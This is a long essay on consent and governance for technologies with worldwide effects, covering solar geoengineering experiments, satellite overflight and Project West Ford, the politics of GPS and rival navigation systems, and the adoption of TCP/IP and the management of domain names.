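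Researchers who want careful experiments are among the strongest critics of the balloon releases, because they think the releases discredit their own work. Kelly Wanser, who runs the non-profit SilverLining, objected that companies have "misaligned incentives" and will profit from releasing more balloons even if the effects are harmful. *Startups Want To Cool Earth By Reflecting Sunlight*, on the site of CICOES, a climate research institute at the University of Washington, reports that Iseman answered that "all change is scary" and that the climate crisis demands bold action.

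### The cloud brightening test in Alameda

SilverLining also had a problem with consent. On 2 April 2024 a University of Washington team supported by SilverLining began spraying sea salt from the flight deck of the USS *Hornet*, an old aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. The team wanted to check whether its machine could produce salt particles of the right size in outdoor air, and did not intend to alter clouds. A group of schoolchildren came aboard shortly after the test.

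The museum had agreed to host the experiment, but nobody had told the city, which owns the site. Officials learned of it from a newspaper article. They ordered a halt, arguing that the experiment breached the museum's lease, and hired consultants to review its safety. The consultants found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community. In June the city council nevertheless voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

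Officials also did not know what the team hoped to do next. In 2025, journalists published documents, obtained under public-records law, that include plans for a later test to brighten clouds over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. The university replied that its programme was research and that it was not developing plans to alter the weather or climate.

The safety review showed that the spray posed little danger to the city. But the organisers had asked the city to host the first stage of a programme without mentioning the later stages, which would be material facts under the law of ratification. If the council had approved the test, its approval would have been weak evidence of consent to anything larger. Telling the city beforehand might also have saved the experiment, because much of the anger was about the secrecy.

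### Stardust's rules for itself

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up led by former Israeli government physicists, is the best-funded company in the field. It has raised $75 million since 2023, including a $60 million round in October 2025. It hopes governments will pay it to spread millions of tons of particles. In a 2023 presentation to investors, which the company describes as out of date, it projected full deployment by 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year.

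Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company will not deploy anything until governments authorise it (Meyer, 2025, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). In April 2026 the company published a 14-page paper on safety (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). It described the paper as a set of concrete requirements for keeping any solar geoengineering system safe and controllable, and asked scientists to comment. It also updated its guiding principles for research and promised to open its work to independent checks.

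The company had kept much of that work secret, and outside scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could study the particles. In May 2026 it revealed that the particles are made of amorphous silica and are half a micron across, and that a second version has a calcium carbonate core. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company published six papers with the announcement, most of them written with university experts, and is seeking patents. DW reported that before the disclosure David Keith, one of the scientists behind SCoPEx, had warned that a particle safe in the stratosphere could become dangerous by the time it reached the lower atmosphere.

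Stardust has no current plans for outdoor tests, but in the 2023 presentation it told investors that it had already carried some out at low altitude with "test particles". According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, which tracks such projects, the company describes these tests as equipment checks with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows. SRM360 still lists them as an experiment because they seem to have been intended to advance the technology. As in the Haida Gwaii iron case, the people doing the work decided for themselves whether it was research that others needed to know about.

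Shuchi Talati, who directs the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), told Hiar that a company cannot write its own principles and "then applaud themselves for following them". DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* credits the April documents with using the right language about openness and cooperation, but notes that the company had operated largely in secret for years. Voluntary rules can still be useful because they give outsiders something to hold the company to. The most important promise, to wait for governments, is vague. The government that authorises deployment could also be the customer, in which case approval would not come from the people under the particles.

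### Consultation under ARIA

Britain has tried to write the missing rules into the funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that pays for risky research, is spending £56.8 million on a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling, and announced its projects in May 2025. Five of them include outdoor experiments. Each team must do the following, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* and ARIA's *Community engagement*:

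1. Define the experiment, find out which permits it needs, and contact landowners, local authorities and public bodies at possible sites.
2. Consult the local community and let it help to design the experiment, with a budget and expert support from ARIA.
3. Submit the plans and a full record of the consultation to an independent Oversight Committee, which judges whether the engagement was sufficient and meaningful.
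4. Obtain final approval from ARIA's chief executive.

The teams must also assess environmental effects. One planned test would send mineral dust up in a box under a balloon, expose it to the stratosphere and bring it back for analysis without releasing any (SRM360). By April 2026, only a project to thicken sea ice in northern Canada had carried out an outdoor experiment. The committee had sent its recommendations on that project in December 2025, and the chief executive replied in writing (ARIA, 2025).

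These rules would have caught the failures in Kiruna and Alameda, where nobody spoke to local people in time. But the committee only advises, and the head of the agency that pays for the research makes the decision. The consultation also covers only people near the site, who face almost no physical risk, and excludes people in other countries who might live with the effects of a deployment.

### Bans, permits and talks up to late 2026

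American states have mostly considered outright bans. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have passed bans, and Florida's covers releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, weather or sunlight. In the latest session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills, and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The paper attributes many of the bills to misinformation, particularly the false belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying.

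Elected legislatures have a much better claim to speak for their residents than a start-up, even when they are misinformed. But a state ban is an odd way to refuse solar geoengineering, because it stops small experiments inside the state that would have no noticeable effect and doesn't stop another country from releasing particles into the stratosphere.

In the summer of 2026, a cloud-seeding company surprised residents of Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, population just under 60,000, by running tests there. On 20 October, the borough assembly passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get permission, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the world.

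Switzerland withdrew a proposal on solar geoengineering from the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 after countries could not agree on it. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that the subject was not on the agenda at the next assembly, in December 2025, and that nobody tabled a resolution. In May 2026 a working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that the technology was not currently a viable response to climate change, but favoured more research under global oversight.

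African environment ministers have taken the clearest position on solar geoengineering of any large group of governments. In July 2025 they rejected any role for it in addressing climate change and called for a global agreement not to use it, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*.

Interest is growing elsewhere, often in private. More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders from six continents attended a closed three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage and that governance is lagging. Portia Adade Williams, a scientist at a Ghanaian state research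 council, said in September that if President Trump wanted to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment" (Hiar, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026). Any large cooling effect would take longer because it requires a special fleet, but a president could decide that quickly.

### Are ordinary permits enough?

Supporters of small experiments argue that regulators should judge a release by its physical effects. Airliners and ships emit far more sulphur every day than any of these tests involved, and they do so without seeking global consent. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to require disclosure and a permit, as the Kenai borough does, and to let careful research proceed. Under such rules, the Alameda test would have gone to city officials before it started.

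A permit for a small release does not settle whether anyone should pursue the larger programme, and opponents think experiments make deployment more likely. McKinnon argues in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* that research could lock in deployment and so recklessly endanger future people, though she thinks targeted governance could slow or stop this. The record so far gives her argument mixed support. SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda project all ended under fairly mild pressure, which suggests that publicly accountable research is unlikely to become unstoppable. A company with $75 million from investors has a stronger reason to continue, because it can repay them only if somebody deploys its product.

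### The case for a non-use agreement

Academics started the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in 2022. It calls on governments to commit to no public funding, outdoor experiments, patents or deployment, and no support for the technology in international bodies. Its organisers argue that the present international system cannot govern planetary deployment fairly. Hundreds of researchers have signed.

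In November 2026 Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor, and colleagues gave the position a legal basis, which the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Precaution, which states owe as part of their legal duty of care, normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
2. Only deployment at full scale could show how solar geoengineering affects the climate and ecosystems.
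3. Any programme that could supply the evidence would therefore impose the risks it was supposed to assess.
4. States should therefore not develop or deploy the technology or test it outdoors, though ordinary climate research can continue.

The second step is largely right about effects on climate, since the effect of a small release can't be distinguished from natural variation. But small tests can answer narrower questions, such as whether particles clump together or damage ozone, and the results may weaken the case for the technology, as LOHAFEX's did for iron fertilisation. An argument for banning small tests must therefore also assume that research leads to deployment, and the evidence for that is mixed.

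In *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer take their principles from medical research, where a patient can refuse a trial without affecting anyone else. Because nobody can opt out of a change in the climate, they argue that researchers must first obtain the global public's consent in some appropriate form. This requirement applies only to experiments large enough to alter the climate of a region or the world, not to small field tests, although they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

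They also reject unanimity, because it would make every large experiment impossible and democracies rarely require it of themselves. A legitimate institution could decide instead. It would have to meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global bodies, and they would also want the consent of the larger non-democratic states, such as China. Even well-meaning experts would lack legitimacy if no outsider could hold them to account. No such institution exists, so on this view a climate-altering experiment would be illegitimate today, while a SCoPEx flight would need only local agreement and ordinary safeguards.

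### Domination and the problem of a universal veto

A third position concerns power more than risk or consent. In political philosophy, people are dominated when they live at the mercy of a power they cannot check, even if it treats them well. A rich country that could adjust the world's temperature would have that kind of power over poor ones, and the research that creates the capability takes place mostly in rich countries.

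Joshua Horton and David Keith have defended research because the knowledge could benefit everyone, and the global poor most of all. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin replies in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'* that justice requires more than a fair share of the benefits. People should also take part in the decisions and have their own views recognised, so questions of governance belong at the start of research. The African ministers' decision strengthens her point, because many of the people the research is supposed to help live under governments that have rejected it. Francis and Lenzi propose in *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice* to reform the bodies that already oversee science, which is a more modest step than creating a new world authority.

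Concern about domination can also support geoengineering. Smith argues in *Who May Geoengineer* that severe climate injustice can justify radical responses by those who suffer it, including deliberate attempts to cool the planet. If heat threatens a country that did little to cause it, requiring everyone else's consent gives the states that caused the problem a veto over that country's response.

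The main difficulty with a universal veto is that it lets one community block research because of what it could lead to, and so decide for everyone threatened by heat, including people who might want the option and had no part in the refusal. The unilateralist's curse then works in reverse. If ten communities can each veto a worthwhile programme, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is an 82% chance that at least one will. The chance of a reckless launch is the same when any one of ten actors can go ahead and each has the same independent chance of error. Doing nothing also harms people, so a veto is not automatically the cautious choice.

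The reply is weaker against the actual refusals. Alameda refused the use of its own property, and the Saami Council objected to a launch on Saami land without consultation. Neither could forbid Harvard or the University of Washington from trying elsewhere, and Make Sunsets moved from Mexico to Nevada. Local refusals block an experiment everywhere only if every site refuses, and in these cases they mostly stopped institutions that cared about their reputations.

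A community near a launch site should be able to refuse the site for any reason, including dislike of the technology. That doesn't give it authority over research worldwide, just as Old Massett's vote for iron fertilisation didn't give the village authority over the Pacific. An experiment large enough to alter the climate would need more than the approval of one town, company or government.

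## Satellites and GPS

A satellite in a low polar orbit passes over almost every country within a few days, and its owner doesn't need their permission. By contrast, under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international aviation, each state controls the airspace above its territory, and foreign airliners and military aircraft need its agreement to enter. The rule for space dates from October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and no government protested as it passed overhead.

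### How silence about Sputnik became law

American planners had worried about overflight for years. In 1950 Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND Corporation analyst, warned that the United States would have to establish a legal right to fly over other countries before launching satellites, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. Otherwise, he feared, the Soviet Union might threaten countries that hosted American bases.

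In May 1955 the National Security Council approved an American scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. According to a NASA history, one of the council's unstated aims was to establish the principle of "freedom of space". Lai writes in a history of space law that the reasoning was that nobody was likely to object to a harmless satellite in an international science programme, and states that had let it pass would find it hard to object to spy satellites. Historians still disagree about how much this aim influenced the decision.

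Sputnik spared the United States from having to set the precedent for flying satellites over other countries without their consent. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, told President Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, but it could not stop an American satellite from photographing the country that August. Soviet diplomats proposed a ban on spy satellites at the United Nations in 1962 but dropped the idea the next year, by which time the Soviet Union was flying its own.

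The UN General Assembly turned the practice into a principle in December 1961 with Resolution 1721, which commended to states the rule that anyone may explore and use outer space and nobody may claim it. The Assembly repeated the rule in a declaration of December 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty made it binding on its parties in October 1967. Manfred Lachs, a judge at the International Court of Justice who had chaired the UN's legal talks on space, later said this freedom had become law so quickly because states had not protested.

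Sputnik is therefore the clearest success for acquiescence, but governments' silence was poor evidence of consent. Simmons's conditions for tacit consent require people to know that their consent is at issue, and in 1957 nobody had told governments that saying nothing would later count in favour of spy satellites. A protest would not have brought Sputnik down either. The UN votes of 1961 and 1963 are better evidence, because they were unanimous, governments knew what they were voting on, and the voters included some 30 states that had joined since Sputnik's launch.

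Later objections achieved little. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays over the same point on the ground. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of this orbit above their territories, but other states rejected the claim.

### Copper needles in orbit

Sputnik cost the countries beneath it nothing. Project West Ford, an American military experiment, worried people who had something to lose.

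Long-distance radio depended on the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects signals back to the ground. The US military feared that nuclear explosions would disrupt it, and an American test in August 1958 blacked out radio over the Pacific for several hours. Engineers proposed a substitute that no enemy could shoot down, a belt of hundreds of millions of fine copper wires about 3,600 kilometres up. Each wire was 1.8 centimetres long, about half the wavelength of an 8-gigahertz radio signal, because wires of that length scatter it most strongly.

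Optical astronomers expected the belt to scatter sunlight, and radio astronomers expected interference. *'Setting Fire to the Last Forest'* (Barentine, 2025) recounts that in April 1960 a committee of the Space Science Board, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported confidentially that it was "deeply disturbed" and recommended ending the project. The board's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, believed that the Air Force would go ahead anyway and that astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated. He pressured individual members, and in June the committee reversed its recommendation. The board then stated that one test would harm no branch of science, but that an operational system might.

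The board sent technical papers to about 800 astronomers outside the United States, far more disclosure than most military projects allow. But William Liller of Harvard pointed out in one of the papers that he could not check the key predictions, because details of the orbit and the dispenser were still secret.

In August 1961 the White House promised not to plan further launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had evaluated the first. The International Astronomical Union met in California a week later and was not satisfied. It declared that "no group has the right to change the Earth's environment" significantly unless other countries had first studied the plan and agreed to it, and asked governments not to launch until they had shown beyond doubt that doing so would not harm astronomy.

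The United States launched 350 million needles in October 1961, but the dispenser failed. In May 1962 the International Astronomical Union's West Ford committee dropped its opposition. A year later a second rocket carried 480 million needles. Between 15 and 40% of them spread into a belt that relayed radio signals as planned. At its last firm optical detection, on 18 May 1963, the belt was about 1.6% as bright as the night sky. The Space Science Board concluded that it had not interfered with astronomy (Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964)). Most of the dispersed needles fell to Earth around the beginning of 1966, and communications satellites made the idea obsolete.

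The astronomers were wrong about the test, but they had worried mainly about what would follow it. Allan Sandage and Charles Kowal, whose measurements showed that the belt was harmless, calculated that a belt with 100 times the payload could be four times as bright as the natural night sky. This was a worst case, based on their upper limit of 4% of the sky's brightness for the test belt. They feared that accepting "the principle of unilateral contamination" would lead to much worse contamination.

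Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist who had advised the White House on the project, replied that the government had presented its plans to the world's scientists a year in advance. He argued that if weighing the risks could never justify an irreversible act, responsible people would be blocked while irresponsible ones carried on. An editorial in *Science* noted that a secret launch would almost certainly have gone undetected. Both points are fair, and they suggest that openness puts governments at a disadvantage. But the review covered only the experiment's safety, and nobody outside the United States could have stopped it.

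### The duty to consult

The United States defended this position at the UN. In a paper for the March 1962 meeting of the UN committee on outer space, it regretted the astronomers' concern but answered that no other government had officially complained. It also denied that "consultation with and approval by other countries" were conditions for American activities in space.

The Soviet Union and an international committee of space scientists kept up the pressure, and the 1963 declaration included a duty to consult. That duty became part of Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. A state that has "reason to believe" its planned activity could cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful use of space must first consult internationally. Other states may request a consultation.

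Listner's *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* traces Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty to West Ford and finds that, as of 2022, no state had formally invoked either of its consultation provisions. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 weapons test, Japan asked for an explanation only afterwards. Listner suggests that states avoid the procedure because it would expose secrets and give rivals a tool to use against them later. The article requires consultation, not consent, and the launching state judges for itself whether the duty applies.

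Companies now launch most satellites, under licences from their national governments. In 2026, despite hundreds of objections, the US Federal Communications Commission approved an application from Reflect Orbital, which wants to use orbiting mirrors to light up the ground at night. Opponents fear that permission for a planned fleet of 50,000 mirrors will follow, according to the Space.com article *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world*. Astronomers in other countries can file comments with the commission, but it is accountable to Congress.

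### How the United States opened GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) uses the freedom that Sputnik established. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. The receiver's own clock is not very accurate, so it has four unknowns to find, three coordinates and its clock error, and needs at least four satellites:

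measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

GPS signals travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 100 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by 30 metres. Receivers send nothing back to the satellites, so people can use GPS without asking the United States, which has no easy way to count or charge them.

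American taxpayers paid for GPS and the Air Force ran it. The 1973 order that set up the programme required its managers to consider civilian needs, and the 1974 plan included a signal for civilians. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* uses this history to correct a popular story that President Reagan opened the system to civilians after Soviet fighters shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people on board died.

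In the White House's *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (1983), Reagan offered GPS to civilian aircraft once it became operational, which he expected in 1988. The statement did not mention price, although people often quote it as a promise of free service. It made an existing plan a public presidential commitment while the world was angry with Moscow.

The Pentagon also planned to make the civilian signal less accurate. In June 1983, two months before the airliner was lost, it announced that civilian accuracy would be about 100 metres. The method, called selective availability, was to vary the satellites' clocks deliberately, and it could also falsify their orbit data. The Air Force switched it on in March 1990 (National Academies, *The Global Positioning System*, 1995), but soon had to switch it off for the Gulf War because American troops had too few military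 receivers and were using civilian ones.

### The 1994 letters to ICAO

Other governments hesitated to build their air traffic systems around a foreign military's satellites. According to *Sharing Benefits of the Global Navigation Satellite System* (Huang, 1996), they mainly feared that once they had dismantled their own ground beacons, a decision in Washington could shut down air transport in their countries.

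In October 1994, the United States exchanged letters with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. The United States stated that it intended to provide the civilian GPS signal worldwide for the foreseeable future, without direct user fees, and expected to give at least six years' notice before ending it. All of this depended on Congress providing the money. The letters recorded an understanding "in lieu of an agreement", whereas Russia's 1996 letters about its own system, GLONASS, were to count as a mutual agreement.

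Huang nevertheless thought that the American letters contained legal commitments. When the United States renewed the offer in 2007, it called its promises "political commitments", according to the text in the US Mission to ICAO's *ICAO Acknowledges U.S. Offer Continuing GPS Services* (2008). The wording matters because, in the 1974 nuclear test cases, the International Court of Justice held France to public statements that France had intended to be binding. Calling the promises political made a similar ruling against the United States much less likely. ICAO found the terms acceptable. As an organisation of governments, it could speak for aviation, but it gained no power over GPS.

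### The end of degradation

On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ordered the Air Force to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal that night, six years before his own deadline. The government predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20 (*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*). The improvement measured at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, was proportionally larger. On 1 May, 95% of measured positions fell within 45.0 metres of the true location, and two days later 95% fell within 6.3 metres, which reduced the area in which a user might be by a factor of about 50 (*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*).

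In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton called GPS a "global utility" and explained that the military no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere because it could now deny it in a particular region. In 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature (*Selective Availability*).

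Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, attributes the early end of deliberate GPS signal degradation partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of a European competitor. American officials feared that degrading the signal gave other countries a reason to build their own systems.

### Rival systems

Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo, anyway. According to Lewis, the fundamental reason was political. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal". Lewis, then at an American think tank, saw no chance that Washington would cut off GPS to Europe, and reports that Americans therefore suspected a commercial motive. But a country may reasonably object to depending on another's goodwill even when it expects that goodwill to last. In the mid-1990s, a US commission had raised the possibility of giving other countries some part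 in controlling GPS, but Washington was reluctant.

The United States first argued that Galileo was unnecessary, and then that it should be a subset of GPS. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object that Galileo would broadcast on the frequencies of a new American military signal. In a war, the United States would have been unable to jam Galileo without also jamming itself. By 2003 American officials had accepted that they could not stop the project, and the two sides signed an agreement in June 2004. The European Union's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011) contains these main terms:

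1. The two systems must not interfere with each other, except locally in areas of military operations.
2. Each side consults the other before setting technical standards or requiring anyone to use a particular system.
3. Neither restricts access to its open signals except for national security, and both try to provide them without direct fees.
4. Both publish enough information for any manufacturer to build receivers.
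5. A side that wants to change its signals notifies the other, which has three months to raise concerns.

Europe moved its Galileo signals to either side of the American military one. This allows the US military to jam Galileo and civilian GPS in a war zone while keeping its own signal (AIN, *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*, 2007). In return, Europe got an independent system, a common design for future civilian signals and a right to be consulted, none of which it had as a user of GPS. Civilians in a future war zone, who would lose both signals, had no part in the agreement.

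China was more suspicious from the start. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and Chinese accounts claim that the Americans cut off its GPS signal. The South China Morning Post reports that work on China's own system, BeiDou, began the following year. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan quotes a retired officer who instead traced the decision to build it to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Judging by the dates, the crisis seems to have strengthened a project already under way.

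The free GPS signal slowed China's development of its own system, Beidou. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) reports that some Chinese officials asked why the country should pay for a service it already got for free. China completed its global system in 2020. Russia has GLONASS, and Japan and India have regional systems. NDU Press (2022), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, attributes this duplication to states' unwillingness to rely on one another for something they consider essential to sovereignty.

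### The cost of losing the signal

Besides positions, GPS provides the exact time, which telephone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use to synchronize their equipment. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated for the US government that GPS had brought American industry benefits of about $1.4 trillion since the 1980s, and that losing it would cost about $1 billion a day. A 2023 study for the British government estimated that a week without any satellite navigation would cost Britain £7.6 billion, which is more per day than the American figure for an economy about one eighth the size. The two studies counted different things, and the American one looked mainly at private industry, so both figures are only rough guides.

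A total failure of GPS is unlikely, but local loss is now routine. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals so that receivers report the wrong place or time. ICAO recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month (EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*).

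In March 2025 three UN agencies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), expressed grave concern about interference with satellite navigation, and that October ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for it. In early November 2026 interference still affected almost all of NATO's eastern flank in one day, according to *(Putin's electronic wall) GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank* (2026), a post by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. It affected Dutch aviation on 9 November, and RNTF suspects a Russian warship (*Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026)).

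*GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that later that month a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb away and try again. A Danish naval officer blamed jamming over Stockholm mostly on Russia, and an analyst traced it to a ship with its tracker switched off. *No direction home* (Combs, 2026) describes a worldwide surge in jamming that is putting public safety at risk.

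Rival systems like Galileo and BeiDou protect their owners if the United States restricts access to GPS. But they give little protection against jamming, such as from a transmitter in the Baltic, because they broadcast on the same frequencies as GPS or on neighbouring ones.

### Does using GPS show consent?

Supporters of GPS can claim that the world accepted it by using it, an argument people also make about internet protocols. The argument fits the early years fairly well, because the service was free, nobody had to buy a receiver, and a shipping company that distrusted the Pentagon could keep using radio beacons on land. The United States had also published the accuracy it would allow civilians. In 2000 there were a little over 4 million users worldwide (White House, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000), most of whom had presumably chosen it.

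GPS became harder to refuse as others built systems that relied on its signal. The United States shut down Loran-C, its main land-based long-range radio navigation system, in 2010, and France and Norway closed their stations at the end of 2015. Since 2020 aircraft in most of the busiest American airspace have had to broadcast their position, which in practice they get from satellites. Since 2018 the European Union has required high-speed traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and satellites are the usual source. A pilot who follows such a rule has not shown consent, because the law requires it, and neither has someone whose telephone network takes its time from GPS, because they may never have heard of the arrangement.

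Even voluntary use of GPS shows only that people wanted the service. Using it to find a street does not imply approval of its use to guide American bombs. Use also does not settle who should control the system. European and Chinese drivers, airlines and banks kept using GPS while their governments spent billions to stop depending on it.

Other countries gained more influence over GPS from being able to leave it than from using it. That ability helped to end the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal and gave Europe its right to be consulted. Countries that cannot afford their own satellites have no vote in how any of the four global systems is run, but they benefit indirectly because they can now choose among them, and most new phones receive several at once.

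## Internet protocols and the control of domain names

The United States still controls GPS, which it provides for free. It also funded the protocols the internet runs on, but it gave those designs away. In 2016 it gave up its formal authority over the domain name system, 18 years after first promising to.

TCP/IP is a pair of protocols for moving data between computers on different networks. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), the sending computer cuts the data into packets and labels each with a numerical address. Machines called routers pass the packets from network to network without having to read their contents. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the computers at either end number the packets, put them back in order and resend any that go missing. IP requires so little of the underlying networks that it works over telephone lines, radio and satellites. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn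 published the basic design in 1974, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for its development.

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root, is a small file that lists every ending, such as .com or .fr, and the computers that hold its records. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, each with copies in many places, and a computer that has no record of an ending queries one of them to find out where to look. All the root servers must return the same answer, or one name could lead to different places. The whole world therefore relies on a single file, and whoever edits it could in principle delete a country's ending.

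### The switch of 1 January 1983

DARPA's experimental network, the ARPANET, first ran on an older protocol called NCP. NCP allowed only 256 addresses, according to the Internet Society (2016), a non-profit that supports internet standards. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP and made each organisation responsible for converting its own computers. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, edited the network's technical documents and kept its lists of addresses and names.

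Some sites were not ready for the switch to TCP/IP. According to a history by Hochschule Offenburg, a German university, administrators usually gave a grace period to those who explained the delay, then cut off the rest in the spring. *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (Bärwolff, 2009) concludes from the progress reports that the change took more than a year and that the well-known switchover date was only a deadline.

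Users had to adopt TCP/IP to stay on the ARPANET. The Defense Department funded and owned the network, and users had joined on its terms, so it was changing the rules of its own project. The rest of the world had not yet decided whether to adopt TCP/IP.

### The rival standard

Most governments expected to choose networking standards other than TCP/IP. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on a complete set of its own, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Computer makers, telephone authorities and national standards bodies took part. European governments wrote OSI into their purchasing rules, and from August 1990 the United States also required it in federal computer purchases, under a rule called GOSIP. Many American companies preferred OSI to TCP/IP, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015).

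TCP/IP prevailed over OSI, the rival set of protocols from ISO, mainly because people could use it. DARPA had paid for a version that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed with its Unix operating system from 1983, and in 1989 Berkeley released the networking code for anyone to copy. The TCP/IP specifications were free to read, whereas ISO sold its standards on paper. OSI also took years to negotiate, and manufacturers never fully implemented some parts of it.

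Working networks mattered at least as much. Noel Chiappa, an engineer who worked on TCP/IP, thinks that histories dwell too much on the standards process. In *OSI* (2013), he points to TCP/IP's head start in users, because a network is more useful the more people it reaches. The American purchasing rule did not last long. A participant recalls in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that a government panel decided to accept TCP/IP in place of OSI, though he had found no document to confirm it. The government formally dropped the requirement in 1995.

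People's adoption of TCP/IP is better evidence of consent than their adoption of GPS, because governments were promoting a rival to TCP/IP and whole communities declined to use TCP/IP for years. British universities, for example, mostly used their own protocols between campuses into the early 1990s, as Muffett recalls in *Stuff To Read*.

Government policy, as well as the market, shaped the choice of TCP/IP. The US National Science Foundation required it for joining the network it built for universities in the 1980s. Each network that joined also made it harder for the others to stay out, so early adopters had a freer choice than late ones.

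According to a summary quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), the historian Andrew Russell argues that OSI gave more parties a formal voice, while the designers of TCP/IP had to satisfy a single customer, the Defense Department. The title of Russell's 2014 chapter, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, gives his explanation of why the less representative process produced the more successful standard. A small group could decide quickly and fix its mistakes, and everyone else could examine a finished product and decide whether to adopt it.

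### Rough consensus and the revolt of 1992

By 1992 the internet was running short of addresses. The Internet Architecture Board, a small committee of senior engineers whom nobody had elected, recommended basing the next version of IP on an OSI protocol called CLNP. This angered the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the standards, whose members were still comparing several candidates. At its July meeting, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology summed up the mood with a slide that read "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

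Dave Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits. He argues in *OSI* (2013) that the Board's early decision brought to a head an old frustration with how it used its authority. Control over later changes was also an issue. Brian Carpenter, another participant, confirms in *OSI* (2013) that some engineers cared a great deal about keeping control of the core protocol within the IETF. The group continued to consider the OSI option until May 1994, then chose the design that became IPv6.

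The Board backed down in 1992, and its power to approve standards passed to the steering group. A committee drawn by lot from volunteers who regularly attend meetings now selects the leaders of both bodies.

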